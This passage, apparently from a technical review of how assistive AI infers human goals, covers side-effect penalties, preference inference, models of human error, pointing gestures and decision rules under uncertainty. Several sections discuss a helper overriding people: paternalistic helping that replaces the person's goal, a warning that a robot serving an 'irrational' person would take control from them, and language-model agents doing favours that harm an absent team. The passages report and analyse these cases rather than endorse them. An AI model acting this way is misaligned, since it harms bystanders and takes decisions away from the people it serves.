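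Side-effect penalties are also hard to use outside small worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that existing measures require the agent to observe the state, which it can do in a gridworld but not in the open-ended environments where more advanced agents operate.

### Counting other people's goals

Instead of measuring how much the world has changed, an agent can estimate how the change affects other people's prospects. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent a list of possible value functions, each with a probability. A value function says how well someone could do from each state, so it plays the part of V(s, g) for one goal. Leaving out a discount factor, the agent receives

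α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × (the average value of the final state to others)

The researchers call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

They also propose two more cautious versions. One replaces the average with the value to whoever would be worst off. The other counts losses but gives the agent no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start. In an example with six agents, each wants to play with a doll and leave it somewhere for the next one. Under the averaging version, the agent moves the doll closer to most of the agents. Under the worst-case version, it moves the doll to help the agent who is furthest away. Under the version that gives no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would be worse for one of them.

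With the values in the corridor table, both cautious versions keep the door closed as long as there is any chance that the person wants quiet. The worst case is −6 for an open door and 0 for a closed one. If the helper gets no credit for the 4 steps it might save, opening the door can only lose points. These rules avoid harm by giving up most opportunities to help, whereas the averaging version opens the door once the parcel is likely enough.

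Alamdari and colleagues tested the general idea with programs in a gridworld where two agents need the same key to make a box. When α₁ was 1 and α₂ was close to zero, the first agent left with the key, so the second could not finish its box.

| Value of α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
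| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile for any α₂ above 1/90. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, and the total stays the same. Caring more about one agent can also hurt another. In a different example, an agent that cares a lot about a garden's owner builds a fence around the garden, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

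The main gap in this approach is that Alamdari and colleagues assume the agent already has a list of value functions and don't try to explain how it would acquire a realistic one. Inverse planning could supply the probabilities for a person the agent can watch, but not for someone who arrives later. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales, and the researchers concede that choosing coefficients to correct for this may be difficult.

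Helping one person can harm another whose goals the helper ignores. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows this in gridworlds with two simulated people, one whom the helper was trained to assist and a bystander with goals of their own. The researchers measured each person's *empowerment*, roughly how many different outcomes they can bring about by their own actions. In 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a comparison helper that had not learned to assist the other person.

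Relative reachability could miss this loss. Yang and colleagues point out that if a bystander can get to a cell only when somebody else happens to move a box out of the way, the cell remains reachable even though the bystander has lost control over whether they reach it.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a similar conflict among agents built on language models, which sometimes do each other favours that harm an absent team. When the researchers penalised harmful favours, the rate of harm among favours designed as traps fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. This penalty did take the absent team's interests into account, and it still reduced harm partly by reducing help. Feedback about what an agent's earlier actions had broken preserved cooperation better, and it lets the agent look for a safer way to do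 the favour.

### What the state shows about past choices

A helper can't tell from the state alone what is good for the person, but the state can be evidence of what the person wants, because people arrange the world to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this to infer preferences from a single state, without observing the actions that led to it.

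Suppose a person has crossed a room ten times. There are two equally short routes, and one goes over a vase that breaks if anyone steps on it. Someone who doesn't care about the vase picks a route at random each time, so its chance of surviving all ten crossings is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Someone who wants to keep it intact always takes the other route, so it survives. If a helper arrives later and finds the vase intact, that outcome is about 1,000 times more likely if the person wants it intact than if they don't care. If the vase had been in a corner where nobody walks, it would have survived in either case, so finding it intact would not show whether the person cares about it.

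The general calculation considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the observed state s₀. For each possible set of preferences θ, it adds up the probabilities of those sequences:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past actions and states ending in s₀ | θ)

A softmax policy gives the probability of each action, as in inverse planning. θ is a list of weights on features of the state, such as the number of broken vases or apples in a basket. The program, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, searches for the weights that make s₀ most probable. It then adds them to the reward the designer wrote down, which usually covers the task but omits something the person cares about.

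Shah and colleagues tested the program in small gridworlds where a simulated person, Alice, had acted before the robot arrived. They compared it with a robot that followed the written reward alone, one that was also penalized for any deviation from the features of the starting state, and one that used relative reachability.

| Test | Written reward alone | Penalty for any deviation | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
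|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach a door without breaking a vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| the same, with a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| harvest apples without instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| keep a train running, as instructed | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| keep a train running without instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
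| avoid a vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the second test, the deviation penalty made the robot break the train at once, because the train's position was one of the features and a broken train stays where it is. In the apple test, the robot had no written task, but it found two apples in a basket that had been empty before Alice started. The inference program concluded that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and the robot picked more.

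The train tests are most like the open-door problem, because Alice wants a change that looks like a side effect. The train needs a new battery to keep running, but taking one permanently reduces the supply, so both penalties apply. The inference program starts with one of two batteries gone and the train still running, and it infers that Alice wants the train to run. It also infers that she dislikes having spare batteries, which would explain the missing one almost as well. The robot did the right thing in this grid, but the mistaken preference could cause problems elsewhere.

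The program failed the last test because Alice had no reason to go near the vase. The failure also depended on the program having her exact starting position. When the researchers specified only that she could have started anywhere, the program included routes on which she might have broken the vase, and it correctly avoided the vase.

The program also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, there's little evidence about her preferences. If it is too long, the program still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it becomes worse at finding tasks to do, because it would infer that someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps isn't very interested in apples.

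This difference matters to a helper because people often need help precisely when the state isn't what they want. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, give the example of a messy room. A program that infers Alice's preferences from the mess won't infer that she wants the room tidy, even if she would like a robot to clean it. The room may be messy because she doesn't mind, or because she hasn't had time to clean it. The state is therefore better evidence of what a helper should leave alone than of what it should do.

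These tests also gave the program a complete model of how the world works and a short list of features chosen by hand. A later program in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) learns its own features and how to simulate backwards from the observed state. It performed fairly well with simulated moving bodies when it had a few states from an agent already good at the task. The researchers still conclude that information from the state cannot completely replace other information about the reward.

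### Mistakes and choices

Inferring preferences from the state assumes that people brought about what they wanted, but a vase may be broken because someone tripped. The softmax policy allows for random slips, but not for a bad plan that someone carries out perfectly.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two other kinds of mistake. As in Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the modelled person plans a little way at a time and can overlook an obstacle. The person can also temporarily confuse one goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", and has a small chance at each step of doing something unplanned. Because the model represents these mistakes separately, it can explain an odd action as a slip, a bad plan or a confused goal.

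In one experiment, participants watched an agent in a maze of doors, keys and gems like the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used. Each key worked only once. In one clip, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck. As soon as the first door opened, participants were confident that the agent wanted the red gem, even though they could see that it would never reach it. The new model made the same inference. The softmax model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem instead, because that was the only gem the agent could still reach without a key, and a perfect planner would not have wasted the key.

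A helper that used the softmax model here would stop recognizing the person's goal just when the person needed help. The locked-off red gem is a serious problem for someone who wants it and irrelevant to someone who wants the yellow one. If the helper mistakes a bad plan for a change of goal, it will conclude that nothing is wrong.

Across all 16 maze clips, the new model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgments of 18 participants. In a second experiment, 27 other participants guessed which word an agent was spelling with blocks, and the correlation was 0.86. The new model's advantage did not hold for every kind of mistake. Simpler models did slightly better when the agent in the maze took only a few wrong steps, and the softmax model did well on planning errors in the word task that took only one or two actions to undo. The new model's additional detail seems to matter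 most when a mistake is lasting or irreversible.

People can also infer a goal correctly without understanding what went wrong. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake, the participants detected 81 per cent of the mistakes in the maze and 70 per cent in the word task, but they correctly identified the mistaken actions only 20 per cent of the time.

Some mistakes come from temptation or false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A helper that treated this behaviour as a reliable guide to the person's preferences would fetch cigarettes.

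Their model uses *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward after a delay of d is worth 1/(1 + kd) times its full value. If k is 1 and d is in days, $100 today is worth 100, but $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. If both options are 30 days further away, they are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Once the 30 days have passed, the person will prefer the $100 again. A person who doesn't foresee this change may set out for one thing and end up with another, while a person who does may take a detour to avoid temptation.

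In one of the gridworlds, a simulated person walks towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. In another episode, they reach the cafe by a longer route that avoids the shop. Over three episodes, they choose donuts twice and the cafe once. A model that allows only for random error infers that they prefer donuts. The model that includes temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the cafe, because it can explain the detour as a way to avoid the shop.

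Of 50 participants who saw the same three episodes, 54 per cent also chose the cafe. This is close to the model's figure, but the margin of error is 7 percentage points, so it is also consistent with an even split. Better evidence that people consider temptation comes from another experiment, in which 120 participants rated explanations for single episodes. They already knew that the simulated person usually chose the cafe, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. Participants without this background more often explained the route by an ordinary preference or a false belief, such as the person not knowing that a closer donut shop was open.

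People may also do a task badly because they are still learning it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve. The paper proves that some methods can recover the learner's preferences under particular assumptions about how the learner improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate them

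Each of these models assumes what kinds of mistake people make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a helper can't also learn this from behaviour without further assumptions.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into a policy and includes all the person's skills, errors and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

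The softmax formula gives a less extreme example. With β = 1, someone in cell 4 of the corridor who wants the parcel moves right, stays or moves left with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Someone who wants quiet has exactly the same probabilities if β = −1, which makes actions that are worse for their goal more likely than better ones. The two sets of probabilities also match in every other cell between the two ends. The helper could watch this person walk up and down all day without learning whether they want the parcel and walk sensibly or want quiet and usually go the wrong way. The earlier calculations avoided this problem by assuming that β was positive.

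More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly. Preferring simpler explanations would not rule out some absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function, and some absurd explanations have very short programs. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows this policy. Another is that in every state, the person wants only to do whatever they actually do. Each needs a program for the policy and very little else.

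A realistic explanation has to include more. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, and this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to specify such details. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a realistic explanation from one in which the person wants the exact opposite and pursues it exactly backwards, because the two programs have almost the same length.

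A helper that made no assumptions about people could fail badly. For any policy it followed, including doing nothing, there would be some possible reward function under which its shortfall was at least half as large as the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a reasonable way to pursue it. The infants in the marker experiment seem to have made some. The man who reached for a marker and didn't get it could, in principle, have been succeeding at leaving it on the floor, but the infants treated him as failing to pick it up.

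Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help show what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the only hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, but her algorithm would differ depending on whether she calculated from the cards or relied on Bob's behaviour. To detect this difference in a real person, an observer would have to find the corresponding quantities in the brain and know what they represented.

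A helper that assumes people make many mistakes has a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. If the robot had misread a choice as a mistake, it would be acting against what the person wanted. Someone in the corridor who closes a door that the helper has just opened may have done so by accident, but a helper that assumes this and keeps reopening the door will be a nuisance.

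Language models offer another source of normative assumptions. Human writing often describes both what people did and what they were trying to do, so a model trained on it learns many of the assumptions that connect the two. A grandmaster who makes a weak move in a match for a large prize has probably made a mistake. If he makes the same move against his young daughter, he may be letting her win. Even GPT-3, an early language model, gave sensible answers about both cases. This is consistent with the theorem, because the assumptions come from the text and not from the chess moves.

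The helper does inherit whatever assumptions are in the text, including ones that vary from person to person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The helper also needs an accurate description of what it has observed. "He failed to reach the marker" already describes the event as a mistake, while "he stretched out his arm and the marker stayed on the floor" leaves open whether it was one. A system that turns camera images into the first kind of sentence has made the normative assumption before the language model receives any text.

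## Reading pointing and other gestures

A gesture is harder to interpret than a step towards a goal. In inverse planning, pointing from cell 4 of the corridor takes the same effort as standing still, whatever the person wants, so it leaves the helper's estimate of the goal unchanged. The helper can learn from a gesture only by treating it as an attempt to change what someone else does.

Knowing what a person is pointing at doesn't settle what they mean. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (Jiang, Stacy and colleagues, 2021) cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of how someone points to a piece of paper, then to its shape, then to its colour. The gesture looks the same each time. A customer who points at an empty glass wants a refill, but someone who points at broken glass on the floor wants others to keep away from it. *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation*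 (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chef who points at a cupboard. The assistant should probably fetch a knife if they are making a salad and a mixer if they are making a soufflé.

### Recognising a signal

Before a helper can interpret a gesture, it has to notice that the movement is one. An odd movement may be a slip or part of a bad plan, but it may also be a message. The experiments by Royka and colleagues with a moving point showed that people see a message when a path makes little practical sense. Their model of this judgment adds up how well each practical goal g explains a movement a:

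P(practical | a) ∝ P(practical) × Σ P(a | g) × P(g | practical)

If no practical goal explains a movement, it is probably a signal. Inefficiency alone isn't enough to show that a movement is a signal. For example, someone who zigzags towards an object is taking a poor route, but wanting the object still explains where they are going.

The model's output had a correlation of 0.77 with participants' ratings of 23 paths. People rated back-and-forth paths as more communicative than the model did, and paths that wandered off in one general direction as less communicative. People seem to expect to recognize a signal quickly, and a back-and-forth path looks pointless almost at once, while a wandering path looks practical at first.

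Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues, in *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*, ask how a person should move so that an observer will recognise a signal. Their model starts with someone who takes the shortest route to any practical goal but chooses movements at random when signalling. An observer uses Bayes' rule to infer whether a movement is practical or a signal. Someone who anticipates this observer then favours the movements the observer is most likely to recognise as signals.

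The corridor has a practical goal at each end, like one of the layouts they analysed. The table shows their model applied to two steps from cell 4, with equal priors for a practical goal and a signal.

| Two steps | Probability if practical | Probability if signalling at random | Observer's posterior for a signal | Probability if signalling with the observer in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
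| left, left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| right, left | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
| left, right | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |

The observer is certain in the last two rows only because people with practical goals never make mistakes in the model. A person who chooses actions by a softmax rule with β = 1 accidentally steps right and then left about 6 per cent of the time. If the helper also thinks that only one person in ten is signalling, seeing someone go back and forth once raises the probability of a signal from 0.10 to 0.32. Seeing it three times raises the probability to 0.89, because three accidents in a row are very unlikely.

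Two experiments tested whether people signal this way. Participants moved a robot's arm over flashing buttons on a screen to score points. Twelve times in five minutes they heard an alarm that their partner could not hear, and they had to alert the partner using only the arm. The partner did not exist, so participants could not learn from anyone's reactions. When all the buttons were in the top half of the screen, 78 participants made 69 per cent of their signals entirely in the bottom half, where the arm had no practical reason to go. When buttons filled the screen, 77 other participants had no such area, and they moved the arm back and forth much more during alarms.

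Conventional gestures seem to follow the same principle. Royka, Heuser and colleagues examined more than 250 of them from around the world and report that over 95 per cent have forms that help observers recognise them as signals. But a helper that looks only for odd movements may miss some messages. *Guiding Inference* (2023) proposes that people often signal their intentions through efficient actions alone.

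An odd movement can also mark a place. In *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (Buidze, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), pairs of people played a game on a square grid. One player, the sender, knew both players' destinations and moved a token to her own. The receiver watched the path and had to work out his own destination from it. If he got it right, each player earned ten points minus the number of steps in the sender's path. The experiment had two groups, of 29 and 31 pairs, and each pair played 120 rounds.

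| Sender's path | Receiver's success, first group | Receiver's success, second group |
|---|---|---|
| steps off the direct route into the receiver's destination, then leaves it | 87% | 88% |
| goes back and forth between the receiver's destination and the next cell | 63% | 76% |
| passes through the receiver's destination without any special movement | 42% | 29% |

Buidze and colleagues explain the sender's choices with a model in which observers expect a moving token to keep going straight, and consider a turn less likely and a reversal least likely. The sender marks the receiver's destination by making an unexpected move there. The success rates overstate the advantage of stepping off the route, because senders used the other two kinds of path more often in rounds that were already harder, where the receiver's destination lay on the direct route. The receivers also knew that every path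 contained a message, so they had to work out what it meant but not whether there was one.

How people interpret a movement depends on whether they think it was deliberate. In the experiments in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (2025), participants used a speaker's behaviour to work out what a new word meant. They drew much the same conclusions from gaze and pointing as from language, but they did not draw those conclusions when the movements before the word were not part of an intentional message.

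### Relevance

People normally point at something because they expect the other person to act differently as a result, so a helper that recognises a pointing gesture can ask what difference it was meant to make. Jiang and colleagues express this idea as a calculation in both of their studies of pointing. In these studies, the helper does the pointing, because it knows something about the world that the person doesn't.

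A *belief* here is the set of probabilities that someone gives to the possible states of the world. Let p be the person's belief and h the helper's. The helper first predicts what the person will do, using p, because people act on what they themselves believe. It then uses h to judge how well those actions will turn out:

V(p, h) = Σ P(a | p) × Q(a, h)

The sum runs over the person's possible actions, and Q(a, h) is the expected value of action a according to the helper's belief. The *relevance* of a point u is the improvement it brings:

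Relevance(u) = V(p after u, h) − V(p, h)

Suppose a person stands diagonally next to a goal worth 100 points. Two routes lead to it, each two steps long, and each step loses the person 1 point. An invisible monster on one route takes 100 points from anyone who walks into it. Without help, the person chooses each route half the time and gets either −2 or 98, for an average of 48. If a helper points at the monster, the person takes the other route and gets 98. The gesture's relevance is the gain of 50 points. Pointing at a monster on neither route has a relevance of 0, even though the information is just as true.

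The helper chooses among possible points, including not pointing, with a softmax rule:

P(u | s) ∝ exp(β × (Relevance(u) − cost of pointing))

Someone who sees the point can then work backwards to the state that would have made it worthwhile:

P(s | u) ∝ P(u | s) × P(s)

A helper can use the same reasoning to interpret a pointing gesture, with the person's goal in place of the unknown state. In the example of the stiff corridor door, an open door is worth 4 to someone who wants the parcel and −6 to someone who wants quiet. Suppose the helper leaves the door alone unless the person points at it, and then opens it if it is closed or closes it if it is open. With β = 1 and no cost for pointing, the formula gives these results.

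| Door now | Person wants | Relevance of pointing at the door | Probability of pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | parcel | +4 | 0.98 |
| closed | quiet | −6 | 0.002 |
| open | parcel | −4 | 0.02 |
| open | quiet | +6 | 0.998 |

If the helper initially thinks the person is equally likely to want the door open or closed, pointing at the closed door almost certainly means "open it", and pointing at the open door almost certainly means "close it". The meaning changes because without the gesture, the door would stay closed in the first case and open in the second. This inference still requires an initial assumption about how the helper will respond and a list of things the person might want. If that list includes only opening and closing the door, the helper will open a closed door even when the person is pointing at a scratch on it.

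Jiang, Stacy and colleagues tested their model on a small grid, simulating both the helper and the person being helped. The person had one arrow to shoot a monster hiding in one of three cells, gaining 100 points for a hit and losing 100 for a miss. They could walk around and sniff for it, but the smell was unreliable, appearing 85 per cent of the time in cells near the monster and 15 per cent of the time elsewhere. The helper knew where the monster was, but could only choose whether to point at a smell the person had already noticed. The person could therefore learn from the point only that this smell mattered.

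The researchers compared three ways the simulated person could respond to the point: ignoring it, treating it as smelling the same thing a second time, or asking why a helpful partner would have pointed. They ran 100 trials of each at five penalties per step. Asking why the helper had pointed gave the highest average reward, significantly higher than counting the smell twice. Its advantage therefore came from the inference about the helper, not just from giving the evidence more weight.

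The researchers predicted that pointing would help only when steps had a moderate cost. At low costs, the simulated person explores thoroughly anyway, and at very high costs, the simulated person shoots without exploring. As predicted, the three methods did not differ significantly at the lowest and highest costs. But a direct test of whether the differences between methods varied with step cost was not significant (p = 0.41), so this part of the prediction has only weak support.

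### What people point at

The 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues used real participants. In a 5-by-5 grid, a player had to reach a goal without walking into any of three invisible monsters. The rewards were the same as in the example with two routes. Before the player moved, a helper who could see all three monsters pointed at one, which highlighted its cell. The highlight always meant that a monster was there, so this game tests how people choose what to point at, not how they interpret an ambiguous gesture.

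In the first experiment, 20 students played the helper and a program played the person. On maps where one monster had a relevance above 40, the students pointed at it in 81 per cent of trials. Across all maps, they pointed at a monster that wasn't on any of the shortest routes only 4 per cent of the time.

Some maps had two monsters on likely routes, arranged so that every shortest route through the first also went through the second. Warning the simulated person about only the first didn't help much, because other short routes still led into the second. Participants chose to warn about the second in 80 per cent of these trials. To do this, they had to think about what the simulated person would do after the hint, not just which monsters were in the way.

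When the language model GPT-4 was given written descriptions of the same maps, it chose the less useful monster 75 per cent of the time when one monster blocked the way past another. Its explanations sounded much like the participants', but its choices were different. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current models, but it is a reason to judge a helper by what it points at as well as by how it explains itself.

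In the second experiment, twenty students walked through the maps with help from a program that pointed at either the most relevant monster or the one nearest the start. On the 18 maps where these were different monsters, participants averaged 59 points when the program pointed at the most relevant one and 40 when it pointed at the nearest. Their ratings of its helpfulness differed less, at 5.7 and 5.0 on a nine-point scale. Pointing at the nearest monster is a crude rule, so the comparison shows that relevance is useful but not that it is the best way to choose where to point.

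One participant in the first experiment regretted not being able to point at an empty cell, which would sometimes have been a better hint. Outside the game, people can point at an empty space, and the other person then has to decide whether it means "go this way" or "stay away". The game's rules removed this kind of ambiguity, which makes pointing difficult to interpret.

### When the helper knows better

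The relevance formula predicts the person's actions from the person's beliefs but evaluates the results using the helper's beliefs. Jiang, Stacy and colleagues call this *Smithian helping*, after the philosopher Adam Smith. In their example, a friend is excited about singing in a talent show, but you know he sings badly. You could share his excitement, or you could use what you know to imagine the performance and worry about him. Smith thought empathy worked in the second way.

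Psychologists call a related behaviour *paternalistic helping*. Jiang, Stacy and colleagues define it as doing what the helper thinks is good for someone even if that person doesn't want it. Yang and Liberman, in *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, use the term for putting someone's ultimate goal ahead of their request. Under the second definition, the person being helped still decides what counts as success.

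Suppose the person in the corridor points at the closed door because they want the parcel, but the helper can see through a window that somebody has already taken it. The helper can ignore the request and still respect the person's goal, because opening the door wouldn't get them the parcel. But if it leaves the door closed because it thinks the person should be resting, it has replaced their goal with its own. In an assistance game, the person's goal determines the helper's score, so the helper may ignore the request but not replace the goal. In the monster games, both players want the same outcome and differ only in what they know, so those results don't show how a helper should handle a disagreement about what is good for the person.

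Children seem willing to override some requests but not others. *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* (Martin, Lin and Olson, 2016) reports a study of 100 five-year-olds who could give food to somebody who had asked for chocolate. If chocolate would make the recipient sick, the children gave fruit snacks instead, but they did not override the request to give carrots. One explanation is that the children overrode the request only when they could give a similar treat, such as fruit snacks.

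Pointing is a mild way for a helper to act on what it knows. A helper that points to the window lets the person see that the parcel has gone and decide what to do. If the helper silently refuses to open the door instead, the person can't tell why, even if the helper is right about the parcel.

### Reasoning from a shared view

The relevance of a gesture sometimes depends on who could more easily do the job. In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021) describe two people at a table. When one exclaims "the glass!", the other moves her own glass away from the edge. She knows the speaker means hers, because the speaker could have saved a closer one without saying anything.

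In the *Imagined We* model, each partner imagines a single mind that controls both of them and knows only what they both know. Each works out how this mind would divide the task, then does their own part. If the two imagine the same thing, they coordinate without a leader. A signal gives this imagined mind information that only one partner had.

In one test, a simulated person and a helper program share a gridworld containing items of different shapes and colours. Only the simulated person knows which item is the target. The person can walk to it, give up, or send a signal that names one colour or one shape. Reaching the target earns both of them 8 points, and each step by either loses both of them 1 point. Signalling loses no points.

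The helper interprets a signal in three steps. It rules out the items that don't fit, so "red" leaves only the red ones. For each remaining item, it works out who should fetch it. It then favours items that it should fetch itself, since the simulated person would have walked to the others. Suppose there are two red items:

| Red item | Steps for the simulated person | Steps for the helper | Points if the simulated person goes | Points if the helper goes |
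|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| square | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The helper can conclude that "red" means the square, although the word fits both shapes equally well, because a simulated person who wanted the circle would have gone to get it. The simulated person makes the same calculation before signalling. They predict what the helper will do in response to each possible signal, then use their private knowledge of the target to judge whether that would be worthwhile.

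Stacy and colleagues compared this model with two simpler ones. The first accounts for which signals the simulated person could have chosen, but not for who should fetch the item. The second accounts for who should fetch the item, but not otherwise for why the simulated person chose that signal. With nine items on the grid, the full model earned 71.5 per cent of the highest possible score, while the first simpler model earned 3.7 per cent and the second 19.4 per cent. The first scored so low because its simulated person no longer managed to communicate and usually gave up. These figures cover only the trials in which asking the helper was the best choice, so they don't measure performance over a whole task.

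The partners can also reason in layers, with one considering how the other will interpret a signal, and so on. More layers generally helped, but working out who should fetch the item helped more. With six items, the full model's simplest pair earned 77.7 per cent of the highest possible score, while the most sophisticated pair in the model that ignored the division of work earned 50.0 per cent. Both models did worst when a sophisticated simulated person was paired with a simple helper. People who overestimate how cleverly a robot will interpret their gestures might have the same trouble.

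Infants seem to reason in a similar way about who should fetch what. Stacy and colleagues cite an experiment in which 21-month-olds heard an ambiguous request for one of two identical objects. Both were the same distance from the child, but one was closer to the adult. The children fetched the object further from the adult more often when the adult's hands were free and the adult could easily have picked up the nearer one.

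The simulations included no people, and both programs knew exactly how much effort each step would take the other. A real helper often has to guess this. For example, a person with a sore knee who points towards two cups may want the nearer one. A helper that doesn't know about the knee will assume the person could have reached that cup themselves, and will bring the farther one.

### From marks on a grid to real hands

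These programs receive the gesture as an input and don't have to find it in a camera image. In the pointing studies, the gesture is a highlighted cell or a mark on a smell. In the Imagined We simulations, it is the name of a colour or shape. A robot has to detect the arm, decide whether the movement is a gesture and estimate its direction. At a distance of 3 metres, an error of 5 degrees shifts the apparent target by about 26 centimetres, which is enough for the robot to mistake a cup for the kettle beside it.

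Relevance could help correct such errors. Suppose the direction of someone's arm makes the cup 1.5 times as likely a target as the kettle, but a person at that stage of making tea is four times as likely to point at the kettle as at the cup. Together, these give odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the kettle. To estimate the second ratio, the robot needs a model of how people make tea and how much help would be worth at each stage. Even on their small grid, Jiang, Stacy and colleagues had to limit the number of states, because their program solved the planning problem again at each layer of reasoning.

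People can recognise unfamiliar gestures made with real hands. In later experiments by Royka and colleagues, participants watched videos of a woman making everyday movements, such as wiping her hands or moving her hair. Sometimes she made the movement in the wrong place, where it could not achieve its usual purpose, and sometimes she repeated it three times. Both changes made participants more confident that she was communicating, even though they could not see her eyes. The researchers found the same pattern among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon. To recognise a misplaced movement in these videos, a robot would first have to know where the movement is normally made, such as where people put their hands when they move their hair.

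## Choosing what to do while the goal is uncertain

After watching a few steps or a gesture, a helper has a probability for each goal but still has to choose an action. Suppose for now that the person would welcome any help that suits their goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) names three strategies. The helper can try to find out the goal, for example by asking. It can help with the most likely goals, or it can do something that would help with many goals at once.

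### The rule of least expected cost

One rule can choose among all of these. For each action b that the helper could take, including doing nothing, it works out what the person would go on to pay under each goal. It then weights those costs by the posterior:

expected cost of b = Σ P(g) × C(s, b, g)

Here C(s, b, g) is the person's cost of reaching goal g from state s if the helper starts with action b. The helper takes the action with the lowest total.

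In the corridor, opening the stiff door is worth 4 to someone who wants the parcel and −6 to someone who wants quiet. If p is the probability of the parcel goal, opening the door is worth

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

Leaving it closed has a value of 0, so opening it is better only when p is above 0.6. The table uses the posteriors calculated earlier with β = 1.

| What the helper knows | p | Value of opening | Choice |
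|---|---|---|---|
| equal priors, no steps yet | 0.50 | −1.0 | wait |
| equal priors, one step right | 0.88 | +2.8 | open |
| a parcel one day in ten, one step right | 0.45 | −1.5 | wait |
| a parcel one day in ten, two steps right | 0.86 | +2.6 | open |

If the priors are equal, a single step changes the helper's decision. A helper that served the most likely goal would open the door at p = 0.55, even though opening it then has an expected value of −0.5.

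The threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain, here 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6. In the first version of the corridor, a right guess saved one step and a wrong one added thirteen, so the threshold was 13/14, or about 0.93, and that helper should wait for a second step.

### A decision problem with a hidden goal

The corridor has one door and two goals. With more doors or goals, the helper has to plan a sequence of actions while its probabilities for each goal keep changing. Fern and colleagues call this problem a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. As in an assistance game, the helper sees everything except the goal, but here the helper and the person take turns, and the person follows a fixed policy for each goal, not necessarily a good one.

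A helper that knows the person's goal faces an ordinary planning problem. When the goal is hidden, there is one such problem for each possible goal, all with the same states, and the helper doesn't know which one it faces. Its best action can depend on everything the person has done so far, because earlier actions are evidence about the goal.

The proof that this is PSPACE-complete turns a hard logic problem into a task for a helper. The person secretly picks one clause of a logical formula as their goal. The person and the helper then take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false, and the helper scores a point if the secret clause comes out true. The person chooses values at random, so their moves give no information about the clause. The helper can therefore be sure of the point only if it can make every clause true, and deciding whether it can is the original logic problem.

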